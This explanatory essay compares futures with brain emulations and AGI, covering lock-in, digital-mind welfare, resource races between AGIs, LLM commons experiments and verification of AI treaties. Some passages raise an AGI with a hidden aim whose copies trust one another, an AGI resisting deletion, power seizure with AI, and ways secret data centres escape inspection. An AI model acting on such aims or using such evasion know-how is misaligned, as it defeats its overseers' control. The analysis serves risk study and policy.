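Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the problems that very advanced AI could bring, explains why AGI could make the second kind of government more stable. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them, but an automated army and police force built to obey would not desert. In 2010, Shulman described a similar use of emulations. A government could staff its police with copies of one loyal person, perhaps one copy for every resident, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its loyalty changed. He thought this could enforce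 a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. A government with obedient AGI does not need emulations to enforce either one.

Emulation would still offer a ruler a way to avoid dying. 80,000 Hours warns that because digital people do not die or age, their existence could lead to lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can change. A dictator who would have died at 85 could continue as an emulation with several backups. A ban on emulation would not remove the danger of lock-in. Forethought argues that AI could preserve an entire regime, just as people can store and copy a written constitution unchanged for centuries. A dictator who cared more about his ideas than his own survival could leave an AGI in charge.

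The authority also has to get into this position first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race to build AGI: a rival may overtake you, the race may start a war, and everyone may neglect safety to save time. So the authority might prevent a war over emulations, but only after the world had survived the risk of a war over AGI. If several groups end up with AGIs and none can rule the rest, nobody can enforce a worldwide ban on emulation.

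### If nobody ever emulates a brain

If no brain were ever emulated, perhaps because it proved too difficult or AGI made it seem pointless, some harms would never happen. Nobody would die in order to be scanned, no thief could search a scan for passwords, and no court would have to decide which of a person's many copies was legally married. Some danger of spillover would remain, because an unfinished project might still have given AI developers useful ideas about the brain before AGI arrived.

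AGI would give rivals the same reason to strike first, because a country about to run a million copies of an AGI is as alarming as one about to run a million emulated engineers. AGI may also be easier to steal and use, because it might run on a small stolen cluster that could never run an emulated hacker.

The threat to human wages does not depend on emulation either, since AGI can do the same jobs for less. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that copying threatens welfare systems as well as elections. If every digital mind is entitled to a basic income, somebody can use up all public funds by making enough of them. Governments would need rules on copying soon after they gave AI any such rights. Human population growth raises similar problems, but much more slowly.

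Superorganisms might be easier to build from AGI than from emulations. Shulman made the argument about intelligent software in general in a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The emulated engineer would have to accept deletion despite a human fear of death. An AGI has no such fear unless it learns it in training, although it might resist deletion because it could not achieve its goals afterwards. Hanson objects that a group loses what its members have learned whenever it restarts them. This objection is weaker for AGI, because developers can train a single successor on the records of many AI copies.

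This would help the owners only if the copies were loyal to them. If an AGI had a hidden aim, a million copies of it would all share that aim and could trust one another in pursuing it. Emulations of a well-chosen engineer would at least begin with motives that her colleagues knew. In this respect, the world could be more dangerous without emulation.

### Harms that do not need a scanned brain

Abuse is the hardest risk to judge, because it depends on whether AGI can suffer or have interests. Bradley and Saad test their argument on an imagined AI called Antony, built in 2030, which matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Antony has cameras, touch sensors and a body, learns from experience, and has a central workspace that shares information among its other systems. According to global workspace theory, this workspace could be enough for consciousness.

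Antony's makers would have much the same reasons to deceive, confine, edit and delete it as Emma's makers had in her case. Bradley and Saad add that the risks differ. Because Antony is less like a human, its makers can be less sure that it has interests, but they are also less likely to notice what harms it. We know that bereavement would hurt Emma, whereas Antony might suffer "alien harms", which people cannot undergo or even imagine.

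Most experts seem to think that both kinds of mind could be conscious. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters early in 2025. The median participant gave an 88 per cent chance that some brain simulation could in principle have subjective experiences, and a 70 per cent chance for machine-learning systems such as language models. But participants thought machine learning was more likely to produce the first conscious computer system, with a median estimate of 50 per cent, against 15 per cent for brain simulation. The sample probably over-represents people who already take the subject seriously, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. Even so, the answers suggest that giving up emulation would do little to delay conscious computers.

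The number of minds could also be larger without emulation, because the chips that run one emulated engineer could run at least 200 copies of an AGI. If the emulation has a 50 per cent chance of being conscious and each of 200 AGI copies has a 0.25 per cent chance, the expected number of conscious minds is one half in both cases. Replacing emulations with AGI on the same chips therefore reduces the expected number only if we are more than 99.75 per cent sure that the AGI is not conscious. The conclusion would be different if an emulation could suffer far more intensely than an AGI, or if identical copies did not count separately.

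Whether copies count separately depends on what makes a life go well. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that if welfare consists in goals and commitments, two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, and deleting one need not harm them, though the harm grows as the copies diverge. If welfare consists in experience, each running copy may count in full. A more basic question, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) credits to the philosopher David Chalmers, is how many subjects a single AI system contains. That question at least has a natural answer for the emulated engineer.

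Demand for digital minds could be enormous in any case. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) expects that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, most likely virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters. He counts AI systems by visible traits, such as stable goals, a steady personality and the ability to learn, so his figures do not measure how many would feel anything. He also warns that the true number could differ from his estimates by several orders of magnitude.

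An AI might deserve moral consideration even if it felt nothing. *Artificial Persons* (2026) discusses philosophers who base moral standing on complex goals, agency or relationships. Most of Caviola and Saad's participants doubted that a computer without experiences could have welfare, but Caviola and Saad think the participants may have overlooked some of the arguments.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that only living things with a metabolism can be conscious, so people may switch off any AI, however much it seems to suffer. On this view, uploading a mind makes no sense either. If that is right, neither the emulated engineer nor an AGI can feel pain, so a company's choice between them does not affect their welfare.

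Opinions are just as divided in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts. One participant was more than 99.999 per cent sure that the mistreatment of AI was not a real risk, but thought that if it was, people might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. Another thought that treating advanced AI as a mere tool could normalise a moral catastrophe.

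*The Interests of Digital Minds*, an essay on Bostrom's website, answers the sceptics with a story about two pest exterminators who are about to release gas into a sealed building. One thinks he hears knocking inside but isn't sure. The other says that if he isn't sure, they should start. The story shows why doubt doesn't excuse doing nothing, but it makes the choice look easier than it is, because the exterminators can open the door and look, while nobody can yet tell whether an AGI feels anything. For now, the argument mainly supports easy precautions, such as saving an AI's state before deleting it.

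The table shows what happens to each risk in the three cases.

| Risk | Hostile AGI rules | One authority controls AGI | Nobody ever emulates a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation research speeds up other AI | Ends when AGI arrives | Ends when AGI arrives | Possible until AGI arrives, if research stops halfway |
| Sudden conflict | No human rivals remain | Possible before the authority wins, unlikely afterwards | Remains, because of AGI |
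| Wage collapse | No longer matters | Wages may fall, and the authority decides who shares the wealth | Remains, because of AGI |
| Superorganisms | The AGI's copies may form one | The authority may use one as its police or army | Remains, and may be easier to build |
| Abuse of minds | Mind crime | Depends on the authority's aims | Harms to scanned people disappear, while harms to AI may grow |

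### What AGI changes about emulation

If AGI comes first, emulation is more likely to arrive suddenly, but fewer people will want it.

Emulation could arrive suddenly, because AGI might solve the neuroscience when data centres are already full of fast chips. Eckersley and Sandberg worried about this hardware overhang. Steps that would otherwise take decades might take a few years. There would still be some warning, because scanning a human brain would require thousands of microscopes.

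By a rough calculation, the first population of emulations could number in the thousands or hundreds of thousands. By one forecast, the world will have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, enough to run 5,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else. If the stock then doubled every year, it could run 320,000 by the end of 2033. A government that used 1 per cent of the stock then could run 3,200 emulated engineers. If AGI also found a way to run each engineer on a hundredth of the chips, the government could run 320,000.

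But with ordinary emulation software, that same 1 per cent could run 640,000 copies of an AGI, at 100 chips each. Replacing them all with 3,200 engineers would leave the government much weaker, so a rival that had not attacked over the AGI would have little reason to attack over the engineers. This might not hold if the government could not trust its AGI and needed people it trusted for a few important jobs.

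Demand would come mainly from people who want something that AGI cannot provide, most obviously survival. Bostrom and Shulman think that an emulation can be conscious and can count as the survival of the original person, much like waking from a coma. Some people are already having their brains preserved in the hope of revival. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people in that field, quotes one respondent who thinks the question of identity is largely resolved because a faithful emulation of somebody who was enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would be enthusiastic too. But the emulation would share her enthusiasm even if she had not survived, so this doesn't show that she did.

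The survey also mentions the fear that someone who does not care about your interests might control the computer that runs you. This fear should be greatest among the people most likely to buy an emulation, because they believe it would really be them.

At first, only the very rich could afford to survive in this way. If chips keep improving at the present rate and emulations benefit fully, the yearly cost of running the engineer would fall from $350 million now to about $20 million by 2033 and $45,000 by 2048. She could also lower the cost by staying paused for most of the year. In 2033, running for one day a month would cost about $660,000 a year. But AGI might find ways to treat ageing, and someone who can stay alive has much less reason to let technicians slice up her brain. People whose brains are already in storage would not have that option.

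Customers who want to survive would usually want one copy of themselves, whereas employers in Hanson's economy want a million copies of the best worker. A population of such customers would be more varied than Hanson's and grow more slowly. But if AGI does all the paid work, these people would have to live on savings, investments or public support. If an emulated engineer ran out of money, whoever stored her file would decide what happened to her.

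Other customers would want a particular person. Forethought expects a market for convincing imitations of politicians, chief executives and dead relatives. An AI trained on recordings could probably satisfy many mourners for far less money than an emulation, since they mostly want familiar conversation. But an intelligence service that wanted to learn what a dead spy had never told anyone would need an emulation with his memories, and he is very unlikely to have agreed to be emulated.

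Researchers would want emulations too, partly to study illness. Bradley and Saad mention a 2024 project that used a supercomputer to simulate brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease. The project's researchers remarked that virtual experiments, unlike experiments on people, had no limitations. That is reasonable for a simple network, but it would be alarming if researchers said the same about a whole emulated patient, whose illness would be what made the emulation useful to them.

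The fall in demand for emulations seems to matter more to the balance of power than their sudden arrival, since they would add little to what AGI could already do. The sudden arrival matters more for the emulated people, because the first few thousand might be running before there was any law on whether their owners could copy or delete them. The remaining demand would also include some of the worst uses, such as interrogation and experiments on the sick.

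### Would a well-aligned AGI solve the rest?

Some people think that alignment, which means making an AGI pursue the goals its makers intend, is the only problem worth working on now. They argue that if a superintelligent AI is hostile, it will take over and the other problems will not matter, and if it is aligned, people can ask it how to solve them. Forethought sets out this argument and then answers it.

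Forethought accepts that some work can wait. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery, for example, there is little point in searching for drugs by hand. Most research on how to emulate a brain also looks like work that can wait, because AGI would soon redo it better. But the argument for waiting is much less convincing when applied to protecting emulations. It assumes that the AGI serves people who care what happens to emulations, and that these people can agree which software deserves protection, enforce the AGI's advice everywhere, and act before somebody else emulates a person.

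An aligned AGI would not necessarily be kind to everyone. If it is aligned with a company that owns emulations, it may help the company get more work out of them. Forethought worries that a small group could use fairly advanced AI to seize control of a country before superintelligence existed. The group would then control the superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the old balance of power.

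Enforcement would be hard even for well-meaning people. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a society with digital minds must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run one, including private computers. They suggest using a digital inspector that examines everything, reports only whether it found a crime, and forgets the rest. They also think regulators may need to monitor an AI's private thoughts for mind crime. At first, inspectors looking for emulations could focus on large data centres. If an emulation could one day run on a home computer, they would have to look almost everywhere, and a government with that power could easily abuse it.

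AGI might also fail to settle which software deserves protection. It could learn far more about the brain than we know, but the dispute over whether software can feel anything is partly philosophical, and more data may not end it. The AGI's own testimony would also be suspect because, as Forethought points out, companies have a commercial reason to train AI to deny that it is sentient or to say that it prefers to serve. An AGI trained this way would be a poor judge of whether the emulated engineer can suffer. The plan is more awkward still because, by Bradley and Saad's argument, aligning the AGI might have wronged it.

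Even a correct answer would help only if people acted on it. Caviola and Saad's participants expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm within ten years of the first one, but only limited support for giving them full civil rights.

Finally, governments might not agree on rules in time. Treaties often take years to negotiate, and faster thinking does not necessarily make governments agree sooner. Laws written for AGI may also fail to cover emulation. In Bradley and Saad's story, governments ban AI more advanced than a fictional GPT-7, but a company builds Emma without breaking the ban because its research does not use a more advanced model.

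Some agreements are easiest to reach while nobody knows who will benefit from breaking them. Forethought gives the example of the United States and China, which might both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. Once one has won, it has no reason to share. Similarly, companies would lose almost nothing today from a law against running a person's scan without that person's consent, because none of them has a scan to run. The owner of the first profitable emulation would have a strong reason to oppose such a law.

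Some questions can reasonably wait until AGI can help answer them, such as how copies should share a vote or when two copies become different people. The rule about consent should be settled before then, because an emulation of a brain scanned without permission could be running within a few years of AGI, and the emulation's owner might be the person instructing the AGI.

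## Why would several weakly coordinated AGIs still compete for resources?

The AGIs would compete because each could gain by taking more, and none could rely on the others to hold back. This could happen even if every AGI did exactly what its owner wanted. It could also happen whether AGI arrived before or after emulation, because the problem comes from having several powers that cannot hold one another to an agreement.

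Coordination is weak if the parties can talk and trade but cannot verify promises or punish breaches. Two companies in one country can usually coordinate better because a court can read their records and fine them, but two rival governments have no such court. Promises about AGI would also be unusually hard to check. A government that had agreed to run only a million copies of an AGI could run another million in a data centre its rival did not know about.

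### A race that nobody wants

Suppose two countries each have an AGI that faithfully serves its government. Both governments want cheap electricity for households, open farmland and safety from each other. Each can either cap its data centres or build as many as possible. The table gives invented scores for how well the first country does.

| | Rival caps | Rival expands |
|---|---|---|
| First country caps | 8 | 2 |
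| First country expands | 10 | 5 |

Each country scores higher by expanding, whatever its rival does, so an honest AGI will recommend expanding. The rival's AGI gives the same advice, and both countries score 5 when they could have scored 8. A more intelligent AGI would not help, because the advice is already correct. Trade might raise every score, but the advice would not change unless the order of the scores did.

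Competition for one resource would spread to others. More chips need more electricity, and generating and transmitting it takes more land for solar farms and power lines. A country that ran short of land would then have a reason to want its neighbour's land.

The two countries have a better chance of cooperating if they face the same choice every year. Each could cap its data centres for as long as the other did, and expand if the other cheated. But this works only if each can see what the other has built and a year's head start is not decisive, and neither is safe to assume with AGI.

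Something similar already happens on a small scale. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions that programs collecting training data for language models competed so aggressively to download material from small code-hosting sites that they knocked some of them offline. Nobody intended the outages, which resulted from each program doing its job.

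*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI systems can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together, agents with different goals may fight or compete, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The race for data centres is the second kind of failure. Making each AGI more loyal does not prevent it, and could make it worse if loyalty means pursuing one owner's interests at everyone else's expense.

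The owners might eventually lose control as well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. A country that replaces its workers and officials with AI becomes more competitive but needs its citizens less. Every government could regret this and still feel unable to stop first. Citizens could lose most of their influence without any AGI disobeying an order.

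### How selection punishes spending

Competition also changes who holds the resources. Suppose two lineages, each made up of an AGI and its copies and successors, start with equal wealth, and each could double its wealth every year by reinvesting all its output. One reinvests everything. The other spends 10 per cent of its output on things it values for their own sake, such as music, nature reserves or emulations of its owner's dead relatives.

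If both reinvest continuously, the spender grows at nine tenths of its rival's rate. After *t* years,

spender's wealth ÷ rival's wealth = 2^(−*t*/10)

The spender therefore holds half as much as its rival after ten years and about a thousandth as much after a hundred. (If they reinvest only once a year, the figures are about 60 per cent and 0.6 per cent.) More generally, if a lineage spends a share *s* of its output, the ratio of its wealth to its rival's is 2^(−*s* × *n*), where *n* is the number of times the rival's wealth has doubled. Spending 10 per cent halves a lineage's relative wealth in two centuries if the economy doubles every 20 years, and in 30 weeks if it doubles every three weeks.

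The spender still gets richer, but after ten years it has 512 times its original wealth, while its rival has 1,024 times. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. A group may lose its resources and die out, or it may survive indefinitely while its share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. He thinks even the second outcome would be a disaster, because the fastest growers would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

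How bad the second outcome is depends on property. If everybody's property were perfectly secure and nothing were left to claim, the spender could ignore its rival's growth. But Bostrom doubts that a shrinking minority could protect its property for ever, and unclaimed resources would go mostly to the faster growers. If the rival has room to grow a billionfold, it will reach that limit after about 30 doublings, when the spender will have only an eighth as much as the rival.

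Bostrom describes, without predicting, two kinds of world that such competition might produce. In one, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, because buying arithmetic or even personal decisions is cheaper than doing the work themselves. Eventually there may be great wealth and nobody conscious to enjoy it. In the other, the workers are conscious but do only drudgery. He argues that people enjoy jokes, friendship and games because these once helped their ancestors to reproduce, and that nothing guarantees such activities will remain useful.

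One hope is that pursuits such as poetry would survive as a way for future minds to signal their abilities. Peacocks' extravagant tails are a similar signal, because only a healthy bird can sustain one. Bostrom is sceptical, since an auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities using far fewer resources.

A single country cannot easily escape this competition by making its own laws. It could tax its fastest-growing companies to pay for leisure and art, but it would then grow more slowly than countries that did not, and selection would start again between countries. A government that expected this might abandon the tax long before it was overtaken. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control such competition, though a singleton would bring serious dangers of its own.

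The model overstates how certain the process is. It assumes that spending never helps growth, although some leisure and generosity probably make human organisations more productive. It also assumes that the lineages start with equal wealth. A spender that starts with a thousand times its rival's wealth keeps its lead for about 100 doublings, which could be long enough to negotiate a better outcome.

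### The cosmic commons

Nobody owns the stars, and a government on Earth could hardly catch settlers already travelling near the speed of light. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) uses interstellar settlement to examine what happens when whoever arrives first keeps what they find.

In his model, settlers land at a star, build up resources for a while and then launch probes, which he calls seeds, towards further stars. Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony can launch, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. The number of successful new colonies at the frontier, where every star is still free, is

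*G* = *N* ÷ *A*

For example, suppose one seed in 100 survives. A colony that waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds founds ten colonies, while one that launches 200 seeds much earlier founds only two. The second colony's descendants still increase in number, and they reach the next stars first. Launching even earlier has the same advantage, until *G*, the number of colonies each colony founds, falls to 1. The colonies left at the front are therefore those that spread as fast as they can while still replacing themselves. Their speed is *x* ÷ *T*, where *x* is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, and *T* is the time between them.

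At the frontier, each colony uses all its resources to launch seeds, and on average all but one of them are lost. This can happen even if the settlers did not start out caring only about speed, because Hanson assumes that their values vary or can change, and those who stop to enjoy a star fall behind. Stragglers may leave large amounts of resources unused in their hurry to catch up.

Enforcing ownership would take a great deal of resources once somebody had broken away. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, an email he wrote while developing the model, Hanson (1998) says that the resources needed to catch settlers who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Space would not be large enough to end the scarcity either. Bostrom points out that even settlers moving at the speed of light would gain territory only in proportion to a power of the time elapsed, whereas a population of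 copies can grow exponentially.

The conclusion depends on selection acting over many generations of colonies. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* assumes fairly short hops. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, considers probes that travel very long distances, so competition has fewer generations and less chance to change the settlers' behaviour. Hanson himself does not treat the wasteful outcome as inevitable. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he writes that the settlers' character will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

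The same logic applies to anything unowned that the first arrival can keep, such as seabed minerals or useful Earth orbits. A few AGIs could start competing for those much sooner than for stars.

### Could patient agents wait?

A lineage that values music could reinvest everything now, keep pace with its rival and spend on music later. After 30 doublings, a lineage that waited has more than a billion times its original wealth. One that spent 10 per cent throughout has about 134 million times its original wealth and has spent another 15 million times the original amount. The lineage that waited therefore has about seven times the other's wealth and spending combined.

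Space probes could also wait to create happy lives until there is nowhere left to settle. A probe must carry a huge amount of technical information anyway, so an instruction to do this would add almost no weight. Even if it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would fall only a hundredth of a light-year behind one without the instruction over ten billion light-years.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes a general version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that whatever an AI with bad goals might do to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence", influence they can later use for many purposes. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes copy any winning strategy available to an opponent. If the assumption holds, selection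 does not favour bad values, because people with good values can compete just as hard.

But some spending cannot be postponed, such as checking that an AGI is still loyal, because a disloyal AGI may be in control by the time its owner checks. A careful owner may use a tenth of its AGI's output on these checks, which in the selection model is as much of a disadvantage as spending that tenth on music. If both sides race to build more powerful AGI, the careful one must either fall behind or copy its rival's recklessness. Copying may preserve its chance of winning but make it more likely that neither side's values survive.

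Strategy-stealing also protects a group's share of resources, but not the total. If two lineages race for territory, each patient enough to match the other, and together use up 80 per cent of the available resources on speed, each ends up with 10 per cent instead of the 50 per cent it could have had.

Threats are even harder to copy. A rival that cares only about growth can threaten to poison farmland or kill civilians. Its opponent can threaten the rival's chips in return, but can't match the threat to civilians, because the rival has nobody it would mind losing. People with good values have more to lose, and becoming wealthier doesn't reduce this weakness.

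Human owners may also lose ground because they care less about the long term than some AIs do. In the comments on his post, Christiano suggests that this might give such AIs a one-time advantage without changing the basic competition. Wei Dai replies that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. He also sees a conflict between respecting an owner's wishes and competing well, because the owner may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano answers that the AI should serve what its owner would want on reflection, which includes gaining resources and leaving the owner in control of them. He shares the worry that people will hand their resources to an untrustworthy AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

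Patience is therefore a good response to slow competition between lineages with secure property and stable values, but a poor one to a dangerous race. Even after a long wait, a lineage can start spending what it has gained only if it can defend it, and it may never be able to if attackers have the advantage.

### Would very capable AGIs make a deal?

War and wasteful races destroy things that both sides could have shared, so very intelligent AGIs seem to have good reason to negotiate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examined why human governments sometimes fight even though they have the same reason to negotiate.

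Suppose two AGIs dispute territory worth 100. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The first can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and the second 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. The more they would lose by fighting, the wider this range becomes. Fearon gave three possible reasons why rational parties might still fail to agree on a division within it.

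One reason is private information. Perhaps the first AGI has secretly found a software flaw that would disable most of its rival's data centres, raising its chance of victory to 85 per cent. It will now accept nothing below 75 per cent, but the rival still believes the old figure and will offer at most 70. The first AGI could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but the rival would then repair it. Announcing that it has a secret weapon would not convince the rival, because a weaker AGI would make the same announcement. More capable AGIs would estimate each other's strength more accurately from public evidence, but they would probably also be better at hiding things.

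Another reason is that a party may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. For example, a country whose sudden lead in emulation will let it demand more next year may be unable to bind itself to this year's terms. AGIs might have options that governments lack. They could show each other their code, or jointly build a new AGI to enforce the agreement. Bostrom imagines agents that use mind-scanning to prove a permanent commitment to an alliance. But each side would have to verify that the code it had seen was the code running on every computer its rival owned, and AGIs that could do this would no longer be weakly coordinated.

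Finally, the parties may be unable to divide what they want. For example, two governments might both insist on sole control of the first superintelligence. Fearon thought this was rarely a real obstacle, because one side can usually compensate the other, or they can draw lots. But the winner must keep compensating the other side, and the loser of a lottery must accept the result, so this problem largely turns into the previous one.

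Commitment therefore seems the most important of the three. Very capable AGIs would probably avoid many of the wars that humans would blunder into, and trade would give them further reasons for peace. But a peace treaty does not end the competition unless it also limits growth, because AGIs can compete without fighting, as the two lineages in the selection model do.

### Experiments with AI agents

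Researchers have tested whether groups of language models can share a resource without destroying it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test, GovSim, using models that are now old. In one of its three scenarios, five agents fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the group can safely take 50 tons a month from a full lake. If the stock falls below five tons, it never recovers.

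Most of the 15 models tested exhausted the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full 12 months in 53.3 per cent of its runs. That share fell to 33.3 per cent when the experimenters added a newcomer who cared only about its own profit. Communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and the agents also did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. A 2025 replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results.

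Stronger models did better in GovSim, but later experiments make it less likely that the problem will disappear as AI improves. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a newer model a shared battery to supplement their own supplies. They told each agent to keep its own electricity running, and warned that heavy use could reduce the battery's future capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the battery, which refilled fastest when it was half full.

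All three model families preserved the battery when it could regain up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round, but drained it when it could regain at most 9.17. Over 24 rounds, its charge averaged 39 to 58 per cent below the level at which it refilled fastest, depending on the model. The agents could have sustained it by switching off some of their less important equipment.

The models may have failed because they were too impatient. Selfish players following calculated strategies would have preserved the battery if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before, but drained it at 90 per cent. The models behaved like the less patient players, so more patience might have saved the battery without any treaty. It is unclear whether better reasoning would make them more patient. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite other experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation,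 and capable models sometimes failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so.

Willis and colleagues studied something closer to the selection model. They asked three models to write either selfish or public-spirited strategies for repeated games. They then simulated 512 users who deployed these strategies and tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned other users more. In one game, players could pay into a common fund. In another, half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, players harvested a shared resource. The table shows how well the groups did after 2,000 rounds of copying, from 0 per cent (the worst possible result) to 100 per cent (the best).

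| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the large groups. They were less successful in small ones, probably because a group of four more often consisted entirely of cooperators, who then earned enough for others to copy them. This is mildly encouraging if there are only a handful of AGIs, but less so if each manages thousands of companies that compete separately. The players were also anonymous and could not negotiate, unlike governments.

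Enforceable rules helped less than one might expect. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), GovSim agents could write laws as computer code, which took effect automatically if a majority approved. With plenty of fish, 75 per cent of communities with laws survived without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of those without, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could feed only four of the five agents, one of the 40 communities with laws survived in this way, and none of the 40 without laws did.

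The agents had often proposed a law that would have saved the rest by expelling somebody, then voted it down. In a separate test of one such law, 8 per cent of votes favoured it when a preview named the agent it would expel, compared with 55 per cent when the expulsion lay in the future. The agents could enforce any agreement they reached, but could seldom agree on who should bear the loss. Agreement was easier when they had something to divide. When Rehm gave the communities a reserve of 100 units to share out, 11 of 40 survived, ten of them without losing a member.

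These results are evidence that agents that each follow reasonable instructions can ruin a resource they all need, and that testing them one at a time would not reveal it. They are much weaker evidence about AGIs that control countries, because most of the recent experiments used small, cheap models, and none of the agents could hide a data centre or start a war. GovSim also gave every agent the same rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out this limitation and introduces a game in which one agent may seize everything left in the pool, which better models rivals with unequal power.

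### What emulations would add

If AGI does the same work on far fewer chips, running most emulations in a world with several AGIs would be a form of spending. A country that runs emulated citizens for their own sake grows more slowly, like the lineage that pays for music. If they take up 1 per cent of its output, its wealth falls to half its rival's only after the rival's has doubled 100 times, so a small emulated population might last a long time. At 10 per cent, it takes only ten doublings. In a close race, the government would be tempted to run its emulated citizens more slowly, pause them or make them work to cover their costs.

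Emulations might have to be altered to earn enough to keep running. Shulman warns that some alterations to emulated brains might raise productivity but also increase the risk of insanity or a change of values. A cautious group of emulations would refuse such alterations, but under Malthusian competition it might then be unable to afford the computers it ran on. A country could leave the emulated engineer unaltered only if it could accept her being less useful than an edited version.

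Emulations would matter more for security. A government that did not fully trust its AGI might have copies of a loyal person guard its data centres and weapons, though a superorganism of such guards would be harder to deter. Its members could also be useful as treaty inspectors. They would be willing to accept deletion, so their government could restore them to an earlier state before they passed on any secrets.

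Emulation could also make rulers more patient. A ruler who expects to live for thousands of years as an emulation has more reason to reinvest now than one who expects to die at 85. Such a ruler might preserve a shared resource that a shorter-lived one would exhaust, but might also fight harder for permanent control of it.

The worst addition would be a new kind of hostage. A rival who stole the engineer's file could threaten to torture a million copies of her unless her government gave up territory. The government could not rescue her by raiding one building, because there might be copies elsewhere, and even if it gave up the territory, it could never be sure that the rival had deleted them all. This blackmail would put the most humane governments at a disadvantage, because a government that cared nothing for emulations could ignore the threat.

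## How much coordination would end the competition, and what would it risk?

Several AGIs can keep competing because none can make the others keep their promises, so any remedy depends on catching whoever breaks the rules. The table lists five remedies, from weakest to strongest. Only a singleton could end the competition completely, but its mistakes would be the hardest to correct.

| Remedy | Whom it must catch | What an inspector must see | What it leaves |
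|---|---|---|---|
| Secure property in computing power | A thief running copies on stolen chips | Each chip's identity, owner and location | The race to build more chips |
| Limits on copying | A company running more copies than its licence allows | What the chips are running | Rivals in countries without limits |
| Rules for claims in space | A settler who leaves early or takes too much | Every launch, and its cargo | Competition on Earth |
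| Treaty with inspection | A government with a secret data centre | All large stocks of chips, and their use | Rivalry over anything the treaty omits |
| Singleton | Any group able to challenge it | Potentially everything | Misrule with no outside check |

### Property and limits on copying

Secure data centres would make theft and a first strike much less worthwhile. Between countries, this would require a shared register of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors count the chips in each data centre, check their unique identifiers and jointly monitor the gates through which equipment passes, an idea taken from the nuclear arms treaty START. They think the counts could begin within a year and the gate monitoring within two. But even without theft, countries could still race to build more chips.

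A limit on copying would have to cover the speed of emulations as well as their number, or cap the number of chips each company may use for them. Such a limit could keep emulations' wages above their running costs within one country. But that country would grow more slowly than rivals that had no limit, and companies could run their extra copies abroad. If companies could use AGI instead, a limit on emulations alone would barely protect human wages.

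### Could inspectors find an emulation?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspection into checking that declared computers do what their owners claim and making sure there are no large undeclared ones. It describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. The human methods need little preparation, but a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until researchers improve them.

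Secret data centres are easiest to find when they are large. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably spot the cooling equipment of sites using more than 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips. One automatic classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. A deliberately hidden site might escape notice even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an ordinary industrial building would be a much easier hiding place than the seabed, because equipment and workers can arrive without attracting attention.

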